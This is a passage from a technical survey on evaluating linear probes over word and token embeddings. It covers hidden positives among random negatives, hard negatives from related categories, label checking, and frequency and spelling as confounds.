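Some words drawn at random as negatives may be positives. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, a probe's expected accuracy without these hidden positives would be ½ + (r − f)/2, where r is the fraction of true positives it labels positive and f is the fraction of true negatives it labels positive. If hidden positives make up a share π of the negatives, they shrink the probe's lead over chance by the factor 1 − π. The lead of AUC over 0.5 shrinks by the same factor. A researcher who knows π can correct the score by dividing the measured lead by 1 − π. For example, if a probe scores 0.86 and π is 0.1, the corrected score is 0.5 + 0.36/0.9 = 0.90. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows more generally that ROC and precision-recall curves can be corrected once the share of positives in the unlabelled data is known.

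When the concept is narrow and the vocabulary is large, unlisted positives among the random negatives barely lower balanced accuracy. The list of positive emotions has 392 words. Even if the 400,000-word vocabulary contained nine unlisted positive-emotion words for each listed one, π would be only 0.9% and a perfect detector would score 0.996. The effect is larger for broad concepts. If a researcher lists a few hundred proper nouns and draws negatives from a vocabulary in which 32% of tokens are proper nouns, a perfect detector scores only 0.84.

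Hidden positives can also come from the rules for making the list. An ambiguous animal name that missed the 60% threshold He and colleagues applied to WordNet entries would have become a negative for "animal". Li and colleagues warn of the same problem in CSLB, a dataset of 635 words and 395 properties that people attribute to them, because some words have properties that the dataset does not list for them. They advise caution with absolute scores but consider comparisons between embeddings safe. The formula supports this view for balanced accuracy, since the same π shrinks every embedding's lead by the same proportion.

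### Training with hidden positives

The formula concerns testing. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out what happens when hidden positives are also in the training data. They assume that every member of the concept has the same probability c of being on the list, whatever its vector. A word can be on the list only if it belongs to the concept, so

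p(listed | x) = c × p(in the concept | x)

A classifier trained to separate listed from unlisted words estimates the left-hand side, and dividing its output by c gives the probability that the researcher wants. Since c is a constant, the division does not change the ranking of words or the AUC. The cut-off on the undivided output should be c/2 instead of one half. If the list contains a quarter of all animals, even an unmistakable animal has a probability of only 0.25 of being listed, so a cut-off of one half rejects every word, and the right cut-off is 0.125. Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the classifier's output over listed words held out from training.

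Equal class weights remove the need for this correction, at least in theory. With equal weights, the best probe accepts a word if its vector is more typical of the listed words than of the negatives. The negatives are a mixture of words outside the concept and hidden positives, so the condition is

p(x | concept) > (1 − π) p(x | outside) + π p(x | concept)

If a fraction π of the random negatives are concept words, the ideal classifier for balanced classes labels x positive when p(x | concept) > π p(x | concept) + (1 − π) p(x | outside). Subtracting π p(x | concept) from both sides and dividing by 1 − π gives p(x | concept) > p(x | outside), which is the condition for clean negatives. A linear probe may not reach this boundary exactly. But if embeddings inside and outside the concept are both Gaussian with equal covariance, Fisher's direction is also unchanged, because the concept words among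 the negatives shift the mean and add variance only along the line between the two means.

Elkan and Noto tested their method on protein records, for which they could check the true labels. They had 2,453 records from a specialised database as positives and 4,906 random records from a general one as unlabelled examples. Of the latter, 348 (7.1%) were hidden positives. A linear support vector machine trained with all the correct labels had an AUC of 0.9912 and an F1 of 0.947. Trained with the hidden positives among the negatives and an adjusted cut-off, it reached 0.9895 and 0.931. A second method copied each unlabelled record, once as a positive with weight

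w = ((1 − c)/c) × g/(1 − g)

and once as a negative with weight 1 − w, where g is the first classifier's output. This raised F1 to 0.942, close to the result with perfect labels.

Word lists probably violate the assumption that makes this work, because people think of "dog" before "axolotl". If a researcher lists 60% of common animals but only 5% of rare ones, a rare animal has at most a 5% chance of being listed. A common word with a 10% chance of being an animal, judging by its vector, has a 6% chance of being listed (60% × 10%), so it ranks above the rare animal. The ranking reflects which animals people list as well as which words are animals, and changing the cut-off can't fix it. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* describes the usual remedies for biased lists, which either estimate each example's probability of being listed or make restrictive assumptions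 about how the labels arose.

Removing hidden positives by hand is simpler, but it can also bias the score. If the researcher reads only the negatives that the probe accepted and deletes any that are animals, the score can only rise. Hidden positives that the probe rejected stay in the test set and count as correct rejections. To avoid this, the researcher should check the negatives before seeing any scores, or check a random sample to estimate π. If 4 of 200 sampled negatives belong to the concept, π is about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5% to 5%.

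Automatically dropping every negative close to a positive removes hidden positives, but it also removes the most informative true negatives. An animal probe would lose plants as well as unlisted animals from its negatives, which would make its test easier. Elkan and Noto cite earlier work on documents in which selecting likely negatives with such heuristics did worse than keeping all unlabelled examples at a lower weight.

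### From a balanced test to the whole vocabulary

Sutton and Cristianini's test sets contained as many negatives as positives. In a real vocabulary, words for positive emotions are very rare, and this changes the probe's precision. On GloVe vectors, their probe for positive emotions had a recall of 0.902 and a false-positive rate of 0.079, the share of negatives that it accepted. If n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives,

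precision = 0.902 n₊ / (0.902 n₊ + 0.079 n₋)

With equal numbers of listed words and negatives, the reported precision is 0.919. The 2014 GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and the Gigaword news archive cover 400,000 words, according to the Stanford NLP Group, which distributes them. Applied to all of these words, a probe with the same true and false positive rates would accept about 354 of the 392 listed words and 31,569 others, so its precision would be about 1%.

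Vocabulary size matters because the number of positives stays fixed. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained new vectors on a larger version of the same corpus and kept every word that occurred at least 20 times, which gave 1,291,146 words. The table applies the same two rates to several sizes. The rows for 32,000 and 200,000 show the range of language model vocabularies, but the rates come from GloVe, so these rows illustrate the arithmetic and do not predict how a token embedding probe would perform.

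| Words searched | Listed words accepted | Other words accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (balanced) | 354 | 31 | 91.9% |
| 32,000 | 354 | 2,497 | 12.4% |
| 200,000 | 354 | 15,769 | 2.2% |
| 400,000 | 354 | 31,569 | 1.1% |
| 1,291,146 | 354 | 101,970 | 0.3% |

To reach 50% precision in the 400,000-word vocabulary at the same recall, the probe would need a false-positive rate of 0.09%, about 90 times lower than its actual rate. A higher cut-off would lower both the false-positive rate and recall.

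Hidden positives affect precision much more than balanced accuracy. If the vocabulary contained nine unlisted words for positive emotions for each listed one, and the probe accepted 90% of them too, about 3,200 of its 31,569 apparent errors would be correct. Its true precision would then be 11%, ten times the measured figure. The same hidden positives would lower a perfect detector's measured balanced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A researcher should therefore read a sample of the apparent errors before dismissing a probe for low precision.

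### When random negatives fit the question

Random negatives are the right choice for testing whether a probe can find a concept in the whole vocabulary. For example, searching an embedding matrix to expand a short list of animal names will turn up fragments, digits, surnames and foreign words, and the probe has to reject them all. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the probe rejects them by meaning or by spelling. If a probe is trained only on animals and plants, its training data contains no digits or surnames, so the training doesn't ensure that it will reject them. In the invented example with three axes, the probe trained with plants as negatives rejected 69% of random words, while the one trained with random negatives rejected 77%.

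A test meant to estimate the false-positive rate should include as many negatives as possible. With 196 random negatives, the number in each test of the positive-emotion list, a single test can measure a false-positive rate of 8% to within about four percentage points. It can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from zero, because a probe with that rate would usually make no errors on so few words. Testing on every held-out row of the embedding matrix, and reporting precision and recall at the true class ratio, avoids this problem and requires only one dot product per row.

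The same sample is a poor test of whether the probe can tell the concept from closely related ones. LIWC's list of negative emotions has 492 words. A test set of 196 words drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 400,000 would contain 0.24 of them on average, so about four out of five test sets would have none. The probe for positive emotions could accept every word for a negative emotion and still score 0.915.

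## Hard negatives from a related category

Hard negatives are words that are close in meaning to a concept's examples but fall outside the concept. A researcher who wants to know whether a probe for positive emotions also accepts words for negative ones has to include those words in the test deliberately. If an animal probe is tested with only plants as negatives, it can't score well by accepting every living thing or by merely rejecting digits and surnames. But hard negatives are scarcer than random words, and their labels are more often debatable.

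### Where candidates come from

WordNet arranges nouns in a tree, so a researcher can find the concept's entry, move up to its parent and collect the other branches. "Animal" and "plant" both fall under "organism", which makes plant names candidates for an animal probe. Words under the same broader category are called co-hyponyms. A common measure of closeness in the tree is Wu–Palmer similarity:

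similarity(u, v) = 2 × depth(c) / (depth(u) + depth(v))

where c is the deepest category that contains both u and v. The measure depends only on the shape of the tree. As Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, point out, it gives all concepts at the same level the same similarity to a category above them, so it can't tell a typical bird from an odd one.

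Researchers can also find hard negatives with word vectors. They average the positives' vectors, rank the vocabulary by cosine similarity to that average, and take the highest-ranked words that don't belong to the concept. The ranking mixes co-hyponyms with parts, settings, and members of the concept that were accidentally left out of the positives. Rodriguez and colleagues found that, in vectors built from text, "headlight" was almost as similar to "vehicle" (0.82) as "car" was (0.85), and "aquarium" was closer to "sea animal" than "coral" was.

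Choosing negatives this way makes the probe rely less on overall likeness to the positives. Let c now be the direction of the centroid. If vectors have similar lengths, c·x is nearly as large for words at the top of the list as for the positives, so c·(μ₊ − μ₋) is small. If the axes are also uncorrelated and have equal variance, w is proportional to μ₊ − μ₋, so the probe gives little weight to c and has to separate the classes by other differences.

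Picking neighbours with a separate set of vectors, such as GloVe, gives all the models the same negatives. If a researcher uses the vectors under test instead, the list contains the words that those vectors place closest to the positives, so every model gets a different test. Rodriguez and colleagues avoided similarities from the models' own vectors for this reason.

Property norms are lists of attributes that people name for everyday things. For CSLB, the dataset that Li, Kteich and colleagues used, 30 participants described each of 638 concepts, and the published list keeps every property that at least two participants named. A researcher can use the lists to find concepts that share many properties with a positive but lack the one being probed. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of properties that two concepts share divided by the number that at least one of them has.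 Two animals that have 30 distinct properties between them and share 19 would score 0.63.

These sources can give different negatives for the same word. In *COMPS*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) looked for concepts similar to "zebra" that do not have striped patterns. WordNet gave "horse", property norms gave "deer", and GloVe vectors gave "giraffe". A random draw gave "bat".

People can also judge similarity directly. Rodriguez and colleagues used SPoSE, a set of vectors fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. The non-members closest to "bird" included "bee" and "gazelle", and "spear" was close to "garden tool". These pairs look alike or have similar uses, whereas text-based vectors also group things that people merely mention together. More often, though, researchers ask people to check candidates from another source.

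### Wheels, wood and danger in word2vec

Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, trained probes on word2vec vectors to detect properties such as "has wheels" and "is dangerous". They combined property norms, nearest neighbours and human checks, and took their positives from CSLB.

At first they treated a concept as a negative for every property that participants had not listed for it. This mislabelled many words. Falcon, for example, became a negative for "animal" because it was listed as a bird but not as an animal. They then chose negatives by logical exclusion. Food almost certainly has no wheels, so concepts listed as food became negatives for "has wheels". They checked the resulting lists by hand.

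The labels were now cleaner, but the negatives for "has wheels" were mostly food, animals and plants, so a probe could succeed by recognising vehicles, without any information about wheels. Sommerauer and Fokkens therefore collected words near the centroid of each property and near a few seed words, which for wheels were "car", "sledge" and "ship". They also added words that their earlier classifiers had wrongly accepted. Crowd workers judged whether each word had the property, answering "yes", "mostly", "possibly" or "no". Words judged "yes" or "mostly" became positives, and words judged "no" became negatives. Sommerauer and Fokkens left out the "possibly" words and reviewed disagreements themselves.

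They fitted a logistic regression probe to all the words but one, tested it on the remaining word, and repeated this for every word. They compared this probe with a rule that accepts the words nearest the centroid, using whichever cut-off between 100 and 1,000 words worked best for each property. If the probe beats this rule, it is using more than general similarity to the positives.

They report F1, which depends on class sizes. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative words, a probe that labels every word positive has a recall of 1 and a precision of n₊/(n₊ + n₋), so its F1 is 2n₊/(2n₊ + n₋). The table shows this baseline, calculated from their class counts, beside their results. The full sets include both the CSLB words and the crowd-judged words.

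| Property | Set | Positives / negatives | F1, always "yes" | F1, nearest to centroid | F1, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | full | 177 / 104 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Dangerous | crowd only | 131 / 84 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Found in seas | full | 83 / 72 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Found in seas | crowd only | 47 / 28 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Kills | full | 101 / 69 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
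| Kills | crowd only | 67 / 49 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Used in cooking | full | 142 / 61 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Has wheels | full | 79 / 349 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Made of wood | full | 87 / 282 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Black | full | 42 / 89 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Red | full | 29 / 80 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Yellow | full | 24 / 68 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens predicted that the probe would fail on "made of wood", because texts rarely mention what things are made of, but it scored 0.84. They attribute this to a category bias, because many of the negatives were animals and food, which a probe can reject without any information about wood. A probe that accepted all 87 wooden things and rejected only the animals and food would need to reject about 249 of the 282 negatives to score 0.84. This shortcut could therefore explain the whole score if animals and food made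 up 88% of the negatives. If their share was smaller, the probe must also have used something else, though that could be another category rather than wood.

For three properties, they had enough crowd-judged words to run the probe on those words alone, which removed the bias. F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.86 for "dangerous", from 0.97 to 0.94 for "found in seas" and from 0.83 to 0.82 for "kills". They call these drops marginal and say the results support the view that word2vec encodes how things interact with the world.

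The drops are weak evidence about the effect of hard negatives, because the two sets overlap. The crowd-judged words made up 77% of the full set for "dangerous" and 68% for "kills", but only 48% for "found in seas", which had the largest drop. The probe also had fewer words to learn from in the crowd-only runs.

The baseline also changes. For "found in seas", answering "yes" to every word scores an F1 of 0.70 on the full set and 0.77 on the crowd-only set. The probe's own F1 falls by only three points, but its lead over this baseline shrinks from 0.27 to 0.17. For "kills", the lead hardly changes. If false positives and false negatives were about equally common, the "found in seas" probe made roughly five errors on 155 words in the full set and six on 75 in the crowd-only set.

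Collecting neighbours also creates near-duplicates. The "dangerous" set contained both "imitation pistol" and "imitation handgun", and the "kills" set contained both "dengue" and "dengue virus". When the probe is tested on one member of a pair, the other is in its training data, so the crowd-only scores are probably too high. Keeping both members on the same side of the train/test split would prevent this.

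The suspicion of category bias is strongest for "has wheels" and "made of wood", but neither had a crowd-only set. For wheels, the best evidence comes from a few individual words. The classifiers correctly rejected "sled" and "skidoo" and accepted "unicycle" and "ambulance", so they had not simply learned to recognise vehicles. They also labelled "rhinoceros" as dangerous, but not "giraffe" or "zebra".

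### Word pairs with random and related negatives

Research on classifying the relation between two words gives a cleaner comparison, because the same positives can be tested against different negatives. For example, "animal" is a hypernym of "dog", meaning a broader category that includes it, while "dog" and "cat" are co-hyponyms because they share that category. In *Learning to Distinguish Hypernyms and Co-Hyponyms* (2014), Weeds, Clarke and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on pairs of word vectors to separate these relations. They used static vectors rather than token embeddings, built from counts to represent how strongly each word was associated with the words around it.

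*ROOT13* (2016) reports separate scores for each contrast. The scores come from a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) that used up to 13 corpus statistics.

| Contrast | Cosine similarity only | All 13 statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Co-hyponyms against random pairs | 81.5 | 97.3 |
| Co-hyponyms against hypernyms | 60.2 | 93.4 |
| Hypernyms against random pairs | 65.5 | 92.3 |

Replacing random pairs with hypernyms as negatives lowered the score for co-hyponyms by 21 points when the classifier used only cosine similarity, but by four points when it used all the statistics. With all the statistics, co-hyponyms were slightly easier negatives than random pairs for detecting hypernyms (93.4 against 92.3). The difficulty of a negative therefore depends on the information available to the classifier as well as on closeness in meaning.

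A mixed set of negatives can hide such differences, because a single accuracy does not show which kind of negative caused the errors. *Network Features Based Co-hyponymy Detection* (2018) describes a dataset by Weeds and colleagues with 5,835 noun pairs. Half are co-hyponyms, and the rest are split evenly between hypernyms, parts of things (such as "wheel" for "car") and random words. A rule that rejected only the random pairs would have an accuracy of 0.67. *Using Distributional Thesaurus Embedding for Co-hyponymy Detection* (2020) lists accuracies for the methods of Weeds and colleagues on this dataset. A linear classifier on the difference between the two vectors scored 0.62, below that rule, and a cut-off on cosine similarity scored 0.79.

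Hard negatives can also correct what a classifier learns. The classifier in *ROOT13* at first accepted pairs such as "dog–vehicle" and "car–animal" as hypernyms. It had apparently learned to recognize category words like "vehicle" and "animal" regardless of the word they were paired with. Adding such mismatched pairs to the training data as negatives removed the error with no appreciable loss of accuracy.

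### Similar and random negatives in language models

Misra and colleagues built the largest of these comparisons for language models. COMPS contains 49,280 sentence pairs covering 521 concepts and 3,645 properties. In each pair, one sentence attributes a property to a concept that has it ("A robin can fly") and the other to a concept that doesn't ("A penguin can fly"). For every positive concept, they chose the most similar negative according to each of WordNet, property norms and GloVe, plus a random one. They compared the probability a model gave to "can fly" after "A robin" and after "A penguin". The model is correct if that probability is higher in the true sentence, so guessing scores 50%.

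Misra and colleagues tested 22 models, the largest of which was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. All of them were much more accurate on random negatives than on similar ones, by as much as 25 points. The highest accuracy on any kind of similar negative was 76%, from GPT-J. The lowest accuracy on random negatives was 71%, from a model with 125 million parameters. The three sources of similar negatives gave about the same accuracy. Misra and colleagues also counted how often a model was right against all four negatives for the same concept and property. GPT-J had the highest share, 53%, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

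COMPS tests the behaviour of whole models, not probes on embeddings, so its results may reflect a model's later layers and not its embedding rows. *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It translates the COMPS materials into 17 languages and trains logistic regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's hidden states to separate true from false sentences. The high scores all came from random negatives, such as "wren" for a property of toasters. Scores were lower when the negative was "coffee maker", "refrigerator" or "kettle". These probes used the hidden state at the end of a sentence, so the results don't show how much lower a probe on single embedding rows would score with related negatives.

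Rodriguez and colleagues tested category membership, which is closer to the usual task of a word probe. They took 44 categories, such as "bird" and "garden tool", from a database of everyday objects. For each category with k members, they chose the k/2 most similar and the k/2 least similar non-members. They then asked four language models questions about a made-up property, such as "Given that garden tools are daxable, is it true that spears are daxable?" A model that relied only on category membership would answer yes for members and no for non-members.

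The models answered correctly in 79% to 90% of cases, but similarity to the category affected their answers. For "garden tool", Gemma-2-9B gave "yes" a probability of 0.99 for "shovel" and 0.76 for "hose", a less similar member. Among non-members, it gave 0.55 for "spear" and 0.01 for "ham". A test with only "ham" as a negative would have missed the mistake on "spear".

They also looked for the part of the hidden states that determines the answer. Their method learns a rotation of the hidden state, copies part of the rotated vector from one question to another, and checks whether the answer changes as membership predicts. When similarity was measured by people's odd-one-out choices, the method trained on a balanced mix worked in 80% to 85% of test cases, but in 63% to 67% on a harder test containing only dissimilar members and similar non-members. With text-based similarity, the drop was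 only three to five points. A word probe could use the same design, with unusual members of the concept added to the positives and close non-members added to the negatives.

There is much less evidence for rows of a token embedding matrix. In *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings*, Li, Bouraoui and colleagues (2020) trained linear classifiers on the input embeddings of BERT and RoBERTa, averaging the rows when a word had several tokens. One of their datasets had genuine negatives for every property. For another, CSLB, they used random nouns as negatives in training and words from other classes in testing, with five test negatives per positive. BERT's embeddings scored an F1 of 0.59 on the first dataset and 0.41 on CSLB, and RoBERTa's scored 0.34 and 0.26. These results don't show that genuine negatives are easier, because the datasets also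 differ in their words, properties and class sizes, and CSLB has many missing labels. Genuine negatives also aren't necessarily hard ones. A clean comparison would keep the positives and the embedding matrix fixed and change only the negatives.

### Doubtful labels near the boundary

The closer a negative word is to the concept, the more likely it is to be a hidden positive, meaning a word that belongs to the concept but lacks the label. In the CSLB property norms, for example, Misra and colleagues found that participants had listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals. At least 28% of a random draw from the 515 concepts without that label would be hidden positives, so a perfect detector's balanced accuracy would be at most 0.86. If the researcher instead drew hard negatives from the other animals, every one would be a hidden positive, and a perfect detector would score 0.5 because it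 would accept all the negatives as well as all the positives. Misra and colleagues therefore used an extended version of CSLB in which researchers had filled in missing properties by hand.

*Ontology Completion with Natural Language Inference and Concept Embeddings* (Li, Bailleux and colleagues, 2024) shows what such checking involves. An ontology is a set of rules about how concepts are related, for example that every fire boat is an emergency vehicle. Earlier benchmarks made negatives by swapping random concepts into rules. Li, Bailleux and colleagues object that some of these negatives are too easy and others are actually true.

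For their test set, they instead replaced one concept in each valid rule with one of its five nearest neighbours among the fastText vectors. Two annotators trained in formal knowledge representation judged each new rule, and the researchers kept it as a negative only if both said it was false.

They measured agreement between the annotators with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was between 0.80 and 0.83 for small ontologies about wine, economics, the Olympics and transport. It was 0.63 for a large general ontology, 0.62 for one about food and 0.58 for one about genes. Even trained annotators may find specialised terms harder to judge.

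A kappa of 0.58 is less worrying here than it would usually be. The gene ontology had 5,431 valid test rules and 5,044 negatives. If each valid rule produced one candidate, both annotators called at least 93% of the candidates false. When nearly all candidates are true negatives, annotators often agree by chance, which lowers kappa. Across all seven ontologies, the test sets had 9,198 valid rules and 8,467 negatives, so on the same assumption the check removed about 8% of the candidates. If all of those had been true rules and had stayed in the test as negatives, a perfect detector would have had a balanced accuracy of 0.96.

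Keeping only agreed negatives makes the labels more reliable but the test somewhat easier, because the disputed cases are likely to be nearest the boundary. Sommerauer and Fokkens accepted the same tradeoff when they left out words that "possibly" had a property. Researchers who do this should report how many words they dropped, since the score applies only to the clear cases.

Checking every negative is not always practical. Li, Bailleux and colleagues automatically generated 494,708 training negatives for the gene ontology alone and did not check them by hand. They used annotators only for the test set, where a wrong label directly affects the reported score. For a word probe with a few hundred negatives, one person can check them all in an afternoon, and a second person's check can show which labels are disputable.

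### Few words and a single contrast

Many neighbouring categories are small. The database that Rodriguez and colleagues used has 177 animals but only 47 plants, 17 insects and 15 pieces of jewellery, and a tokenizer will split some of these words. If the 17 insects are the only hard negatives for "bird", the test score is as unsteady as it is with a short list of positives. Averaging over many train/test splits gives a steadier score, but the result still depends on the same 17 words.

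Sometimes a dataset contains no suitable negatives. Misra and colleagues note that "is an animal", "can breathe" and "can grow" apply to exactly the same concepts in their data. Probes for these three properties would therefore have identical positives and negatives, and identical scores. Separating two properties requires words for things that have one but not the other. Adding plants to the concept list, for example, would separate "can grow" from "is an animal".

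A small vocabulary is a further problem in word-pair studies, because a classifier can memorise facts about words that appear in many pairs and reuse them at test time. According to *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations* (2016), Weeds and colleagues noticed that this let supervised systems do well even on random vectors. They built another dataset in which each word occurred at most twice, once on each side of a pair, and random vectors could no longer do well on it.

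Taking all the negatives from a single neighbouring category also narrows what the probe learns. An experiment by Sommerauer and Fokkens on words with two senses suggests how this can go wrong. They trained probes for "food" and "animal" on words that name only a food or only an animal, then tested them on a set that included words that can name both, such as "chicken" and "rabbit". The animal probe had an F1 of 0.88, but the food probe had 0.36, well below the 0.79 for answering "yes" to everything. The test had 37 positives and 20 negatives, so an F1 of 0.36 means that the food probe accepted at most about a third of the food words. Every animal word in its training list had been a negative example. The word2vec vectors may contain little about the food sense of these words, as Sommerauer and Fokkens's inspection suggests, but the log-ratio predicts the same failure even if the vectors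 contain both senses.

Using several neighbouring categories reduces this risk. In the invented example with three axes, adding robots to the plants would make the probe use the "living thing" axis again. The researcher can also mix hard and random negatives in training and report the results for each kind separately.

Two categories that are close in meaning can still differ in other ways. In *ROOT13*, adding the two words' frequencies raised the score for classifying pairs as hypernyms or co-hyponyms from 84.9 to 88.2, even though both kinds of pair are related in meaning. Plant names could be rarer, longer or more often split into multiple tokens than animal names, and a probe could use any of these differences to tell them apart.

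## Frequency, length, part of speech and token form as rival explanations

A probe can use a difference in frequency, length or part of speech only if the vectors encode it. Embeddings contain traces of these properties, even though language models aren't trained to store how common or how long a token is, because the properties affect where a token occurs and how often training updates its row of the embedding matrix.

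### Frequency in input and readout rows

Papadimitriou and Prince point out that in an untied model, training changes a row of the input table only when its token occurs in the current batch. Rows of rare tokens therefore get few updates and stay closer to their random starting values. To look for this effect in Pythia-12B, Papadimitriou and Prince sorted the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency and compared the distances between words in each group before and after training. Only the 100 most common words had lost all correlation with their random starting positions. Almost every animal name is rarer than those 100 words, so its input row probably still retains some trace of its starting values.

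They also tested whether the input rows of equally common words lie close together. The correlation between distance in embedding space and difference in frequency rank rose throughout training, even after the correlations with meaning had levelled off about 15% of the way through. The correlation with difference in raw counts did not rise steadily.

Frequency enters the readout matrix by another route, because training updates every row at every position in the text. Suppose the model gives token v the probability p_v. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the token's row by

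Δw_v = η(1 − p_v)h if v is the token that comes next

Δw_v = −η p_v h if it is not

The row of the correct token moves toward the hidden state h, and all the others move away from it. A rare token is hardly ever the correct one, so nearly all its updates push it away from the hidden states that the model produces. The effect on the finished matrix follows from the formula for the model's probabilities, log p_v = h·w_v − log Z, where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging over many contexts gives

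mean log p_v = h̄·w_v − mean log Z

where h̄ is the mean hidden state. The last term is the same for every token, so a token's average log-probability is a linear function of its readout row. A probe with w = h̄ would rank tokens by it exactly. This ranking is not quite the same as frequency, since a word that is likely in a few contexts and very unlikely elsewhere has a low average log-probability for its frequency, but the two should be close.

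*Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) derives a similar result, that output probabilities are log-linear along a common direction of the readout rows, and reports confirming it with a linear regression on the rows. Two papers from 2026 extend this work. *The Direction of Ignorance* identifies a direction for the model's "unigram prior", the probability it assigns each token without any context. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* splits the readout matrix into perpendicular directions, ordered by how far the rows extend along them, and finds that the directions at both ends of this order contribute most to representing common tokens.

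Row length, or norm, also varies with frequency, but not in every table. Lopardo and colleagues plotted norms against frequency for OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. In the untied version, the input norms were still clustered between 0.8 and 1.0, close to their starting values. The untied version's readout norms and the tied version's norms both rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell, so a very common token and a moderately rare one can have the same norm.

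A linear probe can't calculate a norm directly, because the norm depends on the squares of the coordinates. It can often estimate it, however. According to MW and JB, two researchers who published their work on the forum LessWrong, the average of the input rows of GPT-J (2021) lies 1.72 from the origin, while most rows lie only 0.9 to 1.1 from that average. If c is the average and u is a row's deviation from it, then

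‖x‖² = ‖c‖² + 2c·u + ‖u‖²

The first term is constant and the last varies little, so most of the variation in length comes from c·u, which a linear probe can compute.

Frequency is most likely to be mistaken for a concept when the concept's words are much more common or much rarer than the negatives. Examples include the emotion words that Sutton and Cristianini tested and the names of diseases or chemicals, which are rarer than those of household objects. Sometimes frequency and the concept are hard to separate even in principle. Papadimitriou and Prince found that function words such as "the" settled into their final positions sooner than words such as "cat", but could not tell whether the cause was grammatical function or frequency.

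### Changing frequency and nothing else

In *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) separated frequency from meaning by editing the training text. They replaced each occurrence of a word with one of up to 20 invented words. For example, an occurrence of "cat" would become CAT_1 with a probability of about one half, CAT_2 with about one quarter, and so on. The invented words all appear in the same kinds of context, but each is about half as common as the one before.

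They did this for "the", which occurred 38 million times, and for eight randomly chosen words that occurred between 11,565 and 69,511 times, including "lawsuit", "squad", "response" and "protestant". They then trained 100-dimensional word2vec vectors on the edited text, a 482-million-word sample of Wikipedia, and dropped any pseudoword that occurred fewer than 128 times, which left 18 versions of "the" and six of "protestant".

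Within each family, vector length increased roughly linearly with frequency, with a slope that differed from word to word. Direction changed with frequency as well. Rarer versions of "the" had lower cosine similarity to THE_1, the most common version, and higher similarity to THE_18, the rarest. Frequency therefore shifted the vectors in a consistent direction, whereas random error from rare pseudowords having fewer training examples would have lowered both similarities. The other families showed the same trend over shorter ranges.

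Wilson and Schakel also scattered a meaningless word, VOID, evenly through the text, so that it made up 0.5% of all words. The pseudowords made from VOID had vectors about 2.5 long, whatever their frequency. Frequency seems to lengthen a vector only when the word's contexts have something in common. In a second experiment, they kept frequency fixed and moved a growing share of a word's occurrences to random places. Vector length fell roughly in proportion to the share moved. A word with distinctive contexts therefore has a longer vector than an all-purpose word of the same frequency, so two word lists matched on frequency can still differ in vector length.

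This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the design rules out differences in meaning, but it concerns one version of word2vec with one group of settings. Papadimitriou and Prince's results for input rows support the same conclusion, but they compared existing words, whose frequency and meaning vary together.

Frequency also affects contextual vectors, but in a different way. Common words have more senses, and their vectors vary more between contexts. In *Rethinking Word Similarity*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) took vectors for 26,000 words from BERT's last four layers and gave a linear classifier one example of each word. The classifier then identified words in new sentences, choosing among 1,000 each time. Its error rate was 42% for words that occurred more than 10 million times in BERT's training data and 3% for words that occurred 100 to 1,000 times. In an earlier version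 of the experiment, *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) measured the smallest ball that encloses ten of a word's vectors and found a correlation of 0.63 between its radius and log frequency.

These error rates matter to a researcher who makes word vectors by averaging hidden states, though they are not direct evidence about token embeddings. The 2021 study also gives an example of a concept correlated with frequency. The balls for African country names had an average radius 85% as large as those for North American ones, and radius correlated with a country's gross domestic product. A probe for "African country" with European and North American countries as negatives might work partly by detecting names that appear less often in the training text.

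### Spelling and length

Token embeddings contain a good deal of information about spelling, even though a model receives tokens as numbers rather than strings of letters. In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained a small neural network for each letter to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains that letter. They used equal numbers of tokens with and without the letter and kept all forms of a word on the same side of the train/test split. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors.

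| Embeddings | F1, trained vectors | F1, random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.70 | 48.36 |
| RoBERTa | 86.41 | 47.33 |
| GPT-2 | 84.25 | 52.31 |
| BERT (cased) | 78.50 | 47.08 |
| GloVe, 300 dimensions | 67.57 | 49.57 |

The GPT-J average is hard to reconcile with the scores for individual letters, which range from about 83 for some vowels to about 94 for some rare letters. But even the lowest letter score is far above the control.

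Some of the score may come from length rather than spelling, because longer tokens contain more letters. If "e" filled 12% of letter positions at random, 32% of three-letter tokens and 64% of eight-letter tokens would contain an "e". A probe given only token length would then beat chance at detecting "e". The control with random vectors could not reveal this, as in Sutton and Cristianini's study.

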